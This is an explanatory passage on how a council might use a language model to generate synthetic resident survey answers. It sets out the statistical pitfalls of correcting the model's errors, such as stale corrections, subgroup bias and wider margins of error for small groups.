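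The synthetic answers for the two groups also have to be comparable. If the council put more information in the profiles of the 500 than in those of the other 5,000, the model's average might differ between the groups for that reason alone. Both groups need the same model version, prompt and profile fields. The model's fine-tuning data and original training text must not include the 500 people's answers.

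Correcting the result for one question using the model's errors on other questions is risky. In the council's earlier test, the model was 3 to 13 points too high on six transport questions. Subtracting the average error on the other five questions from each result would have reduced the average error from 7.0 to 3.6 points. But the corrected figure for car park fees would still have been 7 points too high, and last year's survey had an average error of only 2.3 points. The formulas for the margin of error also do not apply, because they assume that people have answered the question being corrected.

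A correction also becomes outdated. If the council surveys residents in spring and the first car-free Sunday in June causes traffic jams, the corrected figure still describes opinion in spring. Running the model again in July with the old correction will not reveal the change in opinion unless the model has information about the jams and how residents reacted.

A correction for the whole population can make the estimates for some groups worse. Suppose half the residents drive, and the model's estimates are 11 points too high for drivers and 3 points too high for non-drivers. Subtracting the average error of 7 points from both estimates leaves the one for drivers 4 points too high, but the one for non-drivers is now 4 points too low, a larger error than before. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, a correction for the whole sample reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised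 it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Correcting each group separately avoids this but requires enough people in each. If 60 of the 500 residents are under 25, an estimate from their answers alone has a standard error of 6.4 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the weighted correction reduces it to 5.9, for a margin of error of about 12 points. To learn what young residents think, the council would have to interview more of them.
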